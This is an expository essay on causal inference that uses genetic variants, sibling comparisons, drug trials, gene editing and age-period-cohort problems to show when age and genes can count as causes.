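Parents' genes also affect the home a child grows up in. A mother with variants that helped her stay in education may read more to her children and be able to afford a better school, which helps them whether or not they inherit the variants. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* describes a 2018 study that found this effect, which researchers named "genetic nurture". Variants that parents had but did *not* pass on still predicted how far their children went in education, and these variants can't have acted inside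 the children's bodies because the children didn't carry them.

Researchers can use this fact to correct the error. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* explains that they estimate a trait's association with a variant that parents passed on, then subtract the trait's association with the same variant when parents did not pass it on. If the first association is 0.10 years of schooling and the second is 0.03, the variant's direct effect is 0.07 years.

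### Brothers and sisters

Comparing siblings is another way to hold the parents fixed. If one sister has two copies of a variant and the other has one, they differ because of chance at conception, not because of where their ancestors lived or how rich their parents are.

Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, used data on about 178,000 siblings from 19 studies. When they compared siblings instead of members of different families, the associations with genetic variants shrank by 47% for education, 22% for cognitive ability, 19% for smoking and 10% for height. The associations hardly changed for LDL cholesterol and most other measurements of the body's chemistry. *Applying Mendelian randomization to appraise causality in relationships between nutrition and cancer* notes that these biases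 seem worse for social and behavioural traits than for substances in the blood. We should expect this if the biases come from families and places, since parents' income and choice of partner have little to do with how the liver handles cholesterol.

Brumpton and colleagues used about 61,000 siblings from Norway and Britain to check particular causal claims. The table compares the simple association between two traits with Mendelian randomization estimates, first in unrelated people and then within families.

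| Claim | Simple association | Unrelated people | Within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being 10 cm taller adds years of education | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Each unit of BMI adds percentage points to the risk of diabetes | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Each unit of BMI adds percentage points to the risk of high blood pressure | 2.63 | 1.59 | 1.13 |

Genetic evidence had seemed to confirm that being tall helps people get an education, but that effect disappeared when siblings were compared. The variants were apparently proxies for something about people's families. The claim about diabetes held up, though it still concerns BMI and so has all the problems of a cause that people can change in many ways. The result for blood pressure is less secure, because the estimate within families could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.04 to 2.21. Comparing siblings discards most of the information in a study, including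 everything from families whose children all have the same genotype, so a finding of no effect may mean only that the sample was too small.

The errors in standard studies aren't uniform either, so a researcher can't correct them by shrinking all of a study's estimates by the same proportion. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* found that the correlation between variants' direct effects and the effects that standard studies report was 0.74 for education but only 0.49 for cognitive ability.

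Siblings influence each other, which can distort comparisons between them. Madole and Harden imagine two sisters, Linda and Maggie. Linda inherits a variant that puts her off alcohol, and Maggie, who lacks it, follows her example. If Linda has four fewer drinks a month because of the variant, and Maggie has two fewer because of Linda, the sisters differ by only two drinks, and a researcher who compared them would estimate the variant's effect at half its true size. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, conclude from simulations and family data that sibling comparisons generally fail to recover direct genetic effects. Madole and Harden think it is safest to study one child from each family and take both parents' genotypes into account.

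### Two predictions that drug trials checked

A drug trial can test what Mendelian randomization predicts. In 2006, Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that about 3% of the white Americans in a large study had a variant of the gene PCSK9 associated with 15% lower LDL cholesterol. Over 15 years, these people had 47% less coronary heart disease than those without the variant. Drug companies then developed antibodies that block the protein this gene makes. In the FOURIER trial, published in 2017, 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease received one of these antibodies or a placebo. The drug lowered LDL by 59% and the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related events by 15%.

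The genetic evidence correctly predicted that the drug would help, but not how much. People with the variant had 15% lower LDL and 47% less disease, whereas the drug lowered LDL by 59% but disease by only 15%. The most likely explanation is that people with the variant had had lower cholesterol since birth, while the patients in the trial already had damaged arteries and took the drug for about two years. Mendelian randomization estimates the effect of a lifelong difference, which no doctor can produce in a patient of 60.

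Genetic evidence was more misleading about homocysteine, an amino acid whose levels tend to be higher in people with heart disease. People with two copies of a common variant of the gene MTHFR have about 20% more homocysteine. A 2002 analysis of 40 studies found that they also had 16% higher odds of coronary heart disease, which suggested that homocysteine was a cause. If so, B vitamins, which lower homocysteine, should have protected the heart. But in 2010 Robert Clarke and colleagues combined eight trials with 37,485 participants and found that the vitamins had cut homocysteine by about a quarter without reducing heart disease.

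Two years later, Clarke and a different group of colleagues collected large unpublished datasets on the same variant. Having two copies raised the odds of heart disease by only about 2% in these data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The variant may still have been a good intervention on homocysteine. Researchers had been more likely to publish studies that found a link, and none of Woodward's conditions rules out this bias.

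### Red hair and school

When Howe and colleagues compared siblings, about half of the association between genetic variants and education remained. Madole and Harden conclude that genes cause differences in how far people go in education. Critics have disputed what this means, since no gene directly produces an educational qualification.

In 1972, the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. If these children averaged 60 on a reading test and everyone else averaged 100, replacing the variants for red hair at conception would raise a child's expected score by 40 points. By Woodward's definition, the variants therefore cause poor reading. M2 doesn't exclude this, because the route through hair colour and the school rule starts from the variants. But abolishing the rule would also raise the red-haired children's scores by 40 points,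 so the rule is a cause as well.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for, and in this country reading would be highly heritable. In "Interpreting Heritability Causally" (2017), Kate Lynch and Pierrick Bourrat argue that experts disagree about cases like this because they use words such as "genotype" and "environment" inconsistently. They propose counting variation as genetic whenever a genetic difference started it, even if the effect runs through the environment.

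This is consistent and fits interventionism well, but it leads to some odd descriptions. In the invented company that paid women less, a sperm with an X chromosome would be a cause of lower pay, and part of the pay gap would be genetic in Lynch and Bourrat's sense. But anyone who wanted to close the gap would look at the managers and the college, not at the chromosome. People often take "genetic" to mean "fixed", but in both examples a change in the rules would remove the effect entirely.

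Madole and Harden try to prevent this misunderstanding by distinguishing deep causes from shallow ones. The CFTR variants are a deep cause of cystic fibrosis. A shallow cause makes a difference on average, but its effect varies between people and places and depends on many other causes, and identifying it doesn't explain how it produces that effect. Genetic effects on education, for instance, seem to grow when a society removes barriers to women or poorer children, because a variant can't help a girl through university if no university will admit her.

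They argue that social scientists already accept shallow causes. In the 1960s, researchers in Michigan randomly assigned disadvantaged children to a preschool programme, and by age 40 those children had been arrested less than half as often as the others. Most people would say that preschool reduced crime, even though three of the six people in the study with the most criminal charges had attended it and nobody knows how two years of lessons had such a lasting effect.

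Several replies to Madole and Harden accept that genes are causes in this sense but question how much that tells us. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer thinks nobody seriously believed that genes had zero effect on behaviour, and that researchers still know almost nothing about which variants matter or how. The effects are also small. Researchers often add up the tiny effects of many variants into a polygenic score. According to Shen and Feldman, the score from the largest study of education explained 10–16% of the variation between people, but only about 31% of that was a direct effect, or 3–5% of the total variation.

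In a paper with three other philosophers, Lynch objects that a polygenic score isn't one treatment. They compare three drugs. The first has a single active ingredient, and the second has thousands of weak ones. The third also has thousands, but in each pill a random set of them is replaced by substitutes. A trial could show that any of these drugs works on average. With the third, though, two patients might improve for entirely different reasons, and researchers would have little hope of finding out how it works. Lynch and her co-authors think polygenic scores are like the third drug.

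In their response, Madole and Harden describe an experiment in which American families received housing vouchers at random. The families moved to many different neighbourhoods, so they didn't all get the same treatment either, and their children were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to go to college. Madole and Harden ask whether anyone would refuse to call this a causal effect.

Probably nobody would, and it would be inconsistent to demand more of genes. But the comparison does little to answer the complaint about usefulness. A city that learns that vouchers work can hand out more of them, and families will again move to a similar mix of neighbourhoods, whereas nobody can hand out a mixture of thousands of gene variants. Madole and Harden reply that such genetic effects can still lead researchers to intermediate steps that people can change. Some studies have found, for example, that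 genetic risk of a high BMI already shows in how children eat at age two, and that exercise at 11 may weaken it.

### A variant that doctors rewrote

On a strict agency view such as Collingwood's, a cause has to be something people can change, which implies that until recently no gene variant caused any disease. Strandin objected to Collingwood with the example of an untreatable genetic disease. Doctors have since begun to treat such diseases by changing the gene.

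In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia began treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed for him alone. KJ was born with a severe shortage of CPS1, an enzyme the liver uses to dispose of ammonia, which the body makes when it breaks down protein. About half of babies with this condition die in early infancy. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues describe the treatment in "Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease" (2025). KJ had inherited a different faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent, and the editor corrected a single letter in one copy, in liver cells. In the seven weeks after the first dose, he could eat more protein while taking half as much of the medicine that controls ammonia.

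It is hard to see how his variant could have become a cause of his illness only in February 2025. The doctors chose to rewrite that letter because they already believed it was making him ill. If that belief became true only once they had an editor, they designed the editor on the basis of a false belief.

Collingwood could answer that the variant had always been one of the conditions of the illness, and that only the right to call it "the cause" was new. Before 2025, a doctor could control KJ's ammonia through his diet, so for the doctor the cause of a crisis was too much protein. But doctors had called such variants causes for decades without meaning that anyone could change them.

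Von Wright's view works better here because he asked only what would happen if we could change the supposed cause. On his view, the treatment gave new evidence for the claim about KJ's variant but didn't make it true. The evidence was modest, since there was one patient, no control group and a changing diet. The doctors first tried the editor in mice with the same variant, and Menzies and Price could add that such mice are the kind of model they had in mind for earthquakes.

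The timing of the change also matters. Kristian Markon, in another reply to Madole and Harden, points out that many genetic effects on the brain are probably irreversible unless someone alters the genes early in development. Suppose a variant disrupts a child's brain before birth, and doctors learn to correct the variant in adults. The correction would not help an adult patient, but the variant would still have caused his disability, because a change at conception would have prevented it. An agency theorist can agree if she lets her imagined agent act at conception, when no real doctor could have.

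Embryo selection determines which child is born without changing any embryo's genes. Since the early 1990s, couples in which both partners carry a faulty CFTR gene have been able to have several embryos tested and pick one that won't develop cystic fibrosis. An agency theorist might call the variant a handle, because the couple use their knowledge of the gene to get a healthy child. But Holland would say that we learn nothing from their choice about what would have happened to the same child with a different genotype.

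PCSK9 is a simpler case, because people can now change it in adults. In 2025, Verve Therapeutics reported that a single infusion of a drug that edits this gene in the liver lowered LDL cholesterol by an average of 53% in patients given the highest dose. The company was trying to copy the effect of the natural variants, which had been lowering people's cholesterol long before anyone could edit a gene or knew that this one existed.

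## Age and attitudes: a cause that cannot be set

Chance sets a person's genes at conception, and doctors can now rewrite a few of them. Nobody can set a person's age, but researchers often want to know what difference age makes, for instance to how people react to the news. Berzuini and Dawid discuss this problem using an experiment that Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008) describe in *What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?*

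In 2003, Brader and colleagues recruited 354 white American adults and asked 282 of them to read a mock *New York Times* report about immigration. Each copy stressed either the costs or the benefits of immigration and showed either Jose Sanchez from Mexico or Nikolai Vandinsky from Russia. An artist had put different heads on the same body, so the two pictures differed only in the face. The researchers assigned the versions at random. The remaining 72 people read about mobile phones and car crashes.

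Afterwards, each person could ask the researchers to email Congress in her name to call for fewer immigrants. More than 45% of those who had read about the costs and seen the Mexican immigrant did so, 19 percentage points more than among those who had seen the same man in a report about the benefits. When the immigrant was Russian, it made no difference whether the report stressed costs or benefits.

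Berzuini and Dawid leave out the reports about benefits. They ask whether the immigrant's ethnicity interacts with the reader's age, so that the two together have more effect than we would expect from each separately. The researchers chose which immigrant each reader saw, but they could only record the reader's age.

### Testing for an interaction

Berzuini and Dawid use a game of bowling to explain what they mean by an interaction. Two players each try to knock down a pin. If neither player's performance depends on the size of the other's ball, the chance that both miss is the product of their individual chances of missing. Two causes interact if together they make the outcome more likely than this rule implies.

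The table gives invented figures for the share of readers who email Congress. In each R, the first subscript is 1 if the immigrant is Mexican, and the second is 1 if the reader is older.

| | Russian immigrant | Mexican immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Younger readers | R₀₀ = 0.10 | R₁₀ = 0.20 |
| Older readers | R₀₁ = 0.15 | R₁₁ = 0.40 |

The test is whether

R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀ > 0

Here, 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.15, so by this test there is an interaction. We can check this against the bowling rule. Among younger readers, seeing the Mexican immigrant lowers the share who don't write from 0.90 to 0.80. Among readers who see the Russian, being older lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85. If the two causes worked independently, the share of older readers who saw the Mexican and didn't write would be 0.90 × (0.80/0.90) × (0.85/0.90), or about 0.76. About 24% would then write, but the invented figure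 is 40%.

One assumption of the test is that neither seeing the Mexican immigrant nor being older ever makes readers less likely to write. A researcher who doesn't know the direction of the effects can use a stricter test, which leaves out R₀₀, as long as each effect always runs in the same direction. The invented figures pass this test too, since 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. The original test also assumes that older and younger readers were equally likely to see each immigrant, which random assignment makes reasonable.

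The troublesome assumption concerns confounding. Berzuini and Dawid state it with a regime indicator, which records whether an intervention set a variable or researchers only observed it. They assume that among readers of a given age who saw a given immigrant, the chance of writing is the same in both cases. Random assignment guarantees this for the immigrant. For age, Berzuini and Dawid have to assume it, and it is hard to say what the assumption means when nobody knows what setting a reader's age would involve.

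Much of the result doesn't need this assumption. In the invented figures, seeing the Mexican immigrant raises the share who write by 25 percentage points among older readers and by 10 among younger ones. Each figure comes from a randomised comparison, so we can conclude that the picture has more effect on older readers. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. It requires the picture to be a cause, but age could just be a sign of something else, such as years of schooling. Berzuini and Dawid want to make the stronger claim that age itself interacts with the story. They explain when their test would support that claim, but they don't apply it to the readers' actual answers.

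### Is a broader notion of intervention broad enough?

In the blog post *Counterfactuals and age*, Joseph (2021) calls age a classic problem for epidemiologists who think in terms of potential outcomes. It is easy to imagine the same person with and without a prescription drug, but much harder to imagine her at a different age.

Berzuini and Dawid agree that we can't reasonably think of age as something people can manipulate, but still want to count it as a cause. Psychologists have theories about how age affects people's reactions, and can make informed guesses about how a particular reader would have responded if she had been younger. We can also imagine observing her at several points in her life. Berzuini and Dawid therefore argue that agency theories are too restrictive and can hamper science. Their other example is genotype, which epidemiologists often treat as a cause of disease although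 people usually can't change it. They call for a broader notion of intervention that would include any suitable process from outside the system.

This is a fair criticism of a strict agency theory, but they attribute agency theories to Price, Hausman and Woodward, and only Price holds one. Hausman is one of the best-known critics of these theories, and Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which they cite, rejects agency theories. They say that Woodward's later work loosened the link between interventions and human action, but the 2003 book had already removed it.

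The broader notion works well for genotype, because chance at conception assigns genotypes much as an experimenter would. It is less helpful for age, because no similar process makes one woman 50 and leaves another at 30.

The closest thing to an intervention on age is a process that determines when people are born. Clinics can freeze embryos, and in 2025 a boy was born from one that had been frozen for more than 30 years. Suppose a clinic tosses a coin to decide whether to thaw each embryo now or in 20 years. In about 40 years, the coin toss will have determined whether each person is 40 or 20. But the two groups will also have grown up in different decades, with different schools and different news about immigrants. This could affect their attitudes whatever their age, so the coin toss is a good intervention on birth date but violates Woodward's condition M2 as an intervention on age.

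Physics allows a person's age to vary while her birth date and the current date stay the same. According to relativity, a woman who travelled at 87% of the speed of light for 40 years, as measured on Earth, would be only 20 years older when she returned. But she would have spent those years in a spacecraft, so comparing her with a twin who stayed on Earth wouldn't show the effect of 20 fewer years of ordinary life.

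### Age, date and birth date

Age is the current date minus the date of birth, so it can't vary unless at least one of those dates varies too. A 30-year-old and a 50-year-old compared today were born 20 years apart, and if we compare one woman at 30 and at 50, 20 years of history have passed in between. Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem, where a period is a calendar date and a cohort is a group of people born at the same time.

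The immigration experiment has this problem, because everyone took part in the same year. The older readers had grown up when the United States had far fewer immigrants from Latin America. If the picture of the Mexican affected them more, the reason might be when they were born rather than their age.

Suppose each extra year of age changes a person's score on some attitude by a, each calendar year changes it by p, and each later year of birth changes it by c:

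Score = a × age + p × date + c × birth date

In *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Fosse and Winship (2019) show why data can't tell us what these numbers are. Add any number k to a and to c, and subtract k from p. The score then changes by

k × (age − date + birth date)

which is zero, because age is the date minus the birth date. The new numbers fit the data exactly as well as the old ones.

For an example in the LIFE Newsletter (2025), the psychologist Julia Rohrer simulated data in which a is 0.4, p is −0.3 and c is 0.5. The table shows these true values and three wrong sets that would produce the same data.

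| k | Each year of age | Each calendar year | Each later year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true values) | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A survey on a single day, which compares people who differ in both age and birth date, would show scores falling by 0.1 for each year of age, since 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. A study that followed the same people would show scores rising by 0.1 a year, since 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is only a quarter of the true effect of age. Rohrer points out that a researcher who observed everyone in a country for their whole lives still couldn't tell which row was right.

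Comparing siblings, which helps geneticists remove the influence of families, doesn't help here either. *Age of Parent or Timing of Birth?* considers whether children do better when their parents are older. If a woman has one child at 25 and another at 35, the second child has an older mother but was also born ten years later, perhaps in better times.

The do-operator doesn't solve the problem. The equation that links age to the two dates is true by definition, like the one that makes total cholesterol the sum of its parts, so we can't replace it while holding the dates fixed. A model that includes age but omits the birth date can seem to allow this, but it doesn't specify which date would have to change.

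Fosse and Winship say that no direct intervention could change age, period or cohort while holding the other two constant. In their view, a claim that age affects attitudes is shorthand for a claim about things that go with age, such as getting married or having children at home. They compare this with Sen and Wasow's idea of race as a bundle. The shorthand is harmless as long as researchers remember that they could in principle study the marriages and the children directly.

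### Assumptions in place of data

The problem affects only straight-line trends. Suppose that opposition to immigration rose sharply in one year among people of all ages and fell back the next. Getting older couldn't explain this, because each cohort would then peak at the same age, and so in a different year. Date of birth couldn't explain it either, because it doesn't change from year to year. So the cause must have been something about that year. This reasoning assumes that age, date and birth date don't interact, which may not be true.

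To estimate the trends themselves, a researcher has to add an assumption. For example, she might assume that the date affects life satisfaction only through unemployment, national income and how positive the news is. If she measured these factors, she could work out the effect of the date, and then the other two effects. But if the date also affected life satisfaction in some other way, all three results would be wrong.

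Some statistical models build in the choice without making it explicit to users. Fosse and Winship found that the popular hierarchical age-period-cohort model typically sets the trend for birth date to about zero. In Rohrer's simulated data, this would mean choosing the last row of the table, where scores appear to fall with age although they actually rise.

Fosse and Winship prefer to state weaker assumptions openly and accept a range of answers. Suppose a researcher assumes that neither a later date nor a later birth lowers the score. In Rohrer's example, the effect of age must then be between −0.1 and 0.1. This narrow range excludes the true value of 0.4, because a later date does lower the score. But anyone who disagreed with the result could see which assumption to question. Rohrer uses this method in *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* to study Germans' attitudes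 towards working mothers.

### Following one person

Observing the same woman at different ages, as Berzuini and Dawid suggest, would remove differences in birth date. We could repeat the experiment, showing each member of a group of 30-year-olds one of the two immigrants at random and doing the same when they were 50. If the picture had more effect the second time, age might have made them more sensitive to it, but so might 20 years of arguments about immigration, which could have made people of every age more sensitive. The study would measure the effect of age and the effect of the date together.

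For some purposes, it is enough to know the combined effect of ageing and the passage of time. A political party that wants to predict how today's 30-year-olds will vote in 20 years doesn't need to separate the two, since nobody can get older without time passing. It still has to assume that the next 20 years will be like the last 20. A psychologist who thinks that ageing itself changes how people respond to threats needs to isolate the effect of ageing.

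Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of a particular event from the effect of age. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) uses the fact that an event may affect one group and not another. If one state began a campaign against illegal immigration and its neighbour didn't, we could compare people of the same age and birth year in the two states, before and after the campaign began. Under certain assumptions, this comparison isolates the campaign's effect. It wouldn't separate the effect of age from the effects of events that affected everyone equally.

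### Ageing as something doctors might change

Medical researchers can try to replace age with the bodily changes that usually accompany it. *Beyond age as a confounder* distinguishes chronological age, the number of years since birth, from biological age, a looser idea that includes how well tissues repair themselves. People may be able to influence their biological age, though not their chronological age. If a drug restored a 70-year-old's tissues to their condition at 50, it would change neither her birth date nor the current date, so the age-period-cohort problem wouldn't arise.

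It is less clear what such a drug would have to change. According to *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026), a recent survey of leading experts found no majority view on what ageing is, what causes it or when it begins.

Many researchers use epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on her DNA. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, applied 16 of these clocks to data from 51 studies of diets, drugs, supplements and medical procedures. When the clocks' results were combined, 19 of the treatments lowered people's estimated age and five raised it. After a correction for the number of tests, these figures fell to 13 and three.

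People can change what the clocks measure, but that doesn't show that it causes disease. A person can also move a barometer's needle without changing the weather. According to *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the confusion arises because researchers train many clocks to guess how long ago someone was born, then treat the result as a measure of a hidden biological state that causes disease. A mark on DNA can help predict someone's age whether or not it harms them. *Do we actually need aging clocks?* similarly argues that the methods used to build the clocks don't distinguish the "drivers" of ageing from its "passengers".

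Tanigawa and Iwaki (2026), in *A generator-matrix model quantifies the limited contribution of measured biomarkers*, tested whether common markers of ageing help cause death, as a disease does, or only indicate a person's condition, as a thermometer does. They reasoned that markers that measured what kills people should account for the rise in death rates with age, affect how long people live, and reverse when ageing reverses.

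For the first test, they used data on 23,512 Americans, of whom 4,829 died. In their model, nine blood markers explained only about 7–11% of the rise in death rates. For the second, they used genetic variants as interventions on particular proteins. Variants that raise lipoprotein(a), a known cause of heart disease, were linked to shorter lives, so the method could detect a real cause. But variants that raise cystatin C, a sign of poor kidney function, had no detectable effect on lifespan.

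The third test used skin cells that other scientists had treated to make them younger. The age estimated by an epigenetic clock trained on chronological age fell by about 10 years in one set of cells and 22 in another. A different clock, designed to measure harmful changes, showed no detectable reversal until the cells were close to losing their identity as skin cells. This part of the evidence is weak because the cells came from only three or four donors.

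Tanigawa and Iwaki conclude that these markers track the risk of death but don't cause it. That seems reasonable for the proteins they could test well, but their genetic data were too weak to rule out effects of several others. The findings also don't rule out an ageing process as a cause. If their model is right, most of the rise in death rates comes from something the blood markers don't capture, which a drug might one day change.

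Biological age is also like BMI in that a single number represents many different things. In five studies of drugs meant to clear worn-out cells, Sehgal and colleagues found that some biological-age clocks went up while others went down. If treatments can do this, "reducing biological age by ten years" doesn't specify one change, and its effect on health may depend on how someone does it.

Even a perfect anti-ageing drug would show only the effects of bodily ageing, which is just part of what people mean by age when they ask about attitudes. A 70-year-old with the body of a 50-year-old would still have 70 years of memories. She might also be retired and have grandchildren. If researchers think that retirement makes people more anxious about immigration, they could study a reform that changed when people retire. That would measure the effect of retirement, but they would need other studies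 for the other parts of age.

### The twenty-first birthday

Some laws change a person's situation suddenly at a particular age. In the United States, people can legally buy alcohol from the age of 21. Someone who turned 21 last month and someone who will turn 21 next month are almost the same age, but only the first can legally buy a drink. If drinking or deaths jump at that birthday, ordinary ageing is unlikely to be the reason.

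The economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin used this method in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009). They found that at age 21, the number of days on which young people drank rose by 21% and their death rate rose by 9%. Most of the extra deaths were from car accidents, alcohol and suicide.

The age-period-cohort problem doesn't prevent this inference, because it concerns straight-line trends and this is a jump. If people born in different years all show the jump at 21, neither the date nor their birth year can explain it. The comparison also avoids the difficulty with the frozen embryos, because being born two months earlier would have changed very little for someone apart from when she could buy alcohol, whereas being born 20 years earlier would have given her a different childhood.

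The 9% jump is an effect of age in one sense, because under the present law a person would have faced a higher risk of death this month if they had been born slightly earlier. But that birthday matters because of the law, and many states allowed 18-year-olds to buy alcohol in the 1970s. A legislature could move the jump to another birthday without changing how people age. Similarly, when a country refused to send red-haired children to school, their hair affected their reading only because of the rule.

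Carpenter and Dobkin also used the birthday to estimate the effect of drinking. If drinking days rise by 21% and deaths by 9%, a 10% rise in drinking days should increase deaths by about 4.3%. Geneticists make the same kind of calculation when they use a variant to estimate the effect of cholesterol, and it can go wrong in the same way. The drinking estimate assumes that turning 21 affects deaths only through drinking, but 21 was also the minimum age for buying a handgun from a licensed dealer, which might account for some of the suicides.

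A fake ID changes what a bartender believes about a person's age, but not the age itself. Gong and Zhu propose something similar as a general replacement for the do-operator. They consider it controversial to talk of setting a person's age, but see no difficulty in sending out the information that she is 32. Under their "info intervention", her age keeps its actual value while everything that depends on it responds as if she were 32. One of their examples is what a person would earn if a company received that information.

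This works well for barmen and employers, who act on what they believe. It is less convincing for the readers in the immigration experiment. Telling a 30-year-old that she is 50 wouldn't give her another 20 years of experience. Gong and Zhu could answer that "information" is just their name for the number in the equation for her attitudes. We can put 50 into that equation and calculate a result, but we would still have to decide whether 50 stood for an earlier birth, 20 more years of history, an older body or a different stage of life, and the answer could depend on which we chose.
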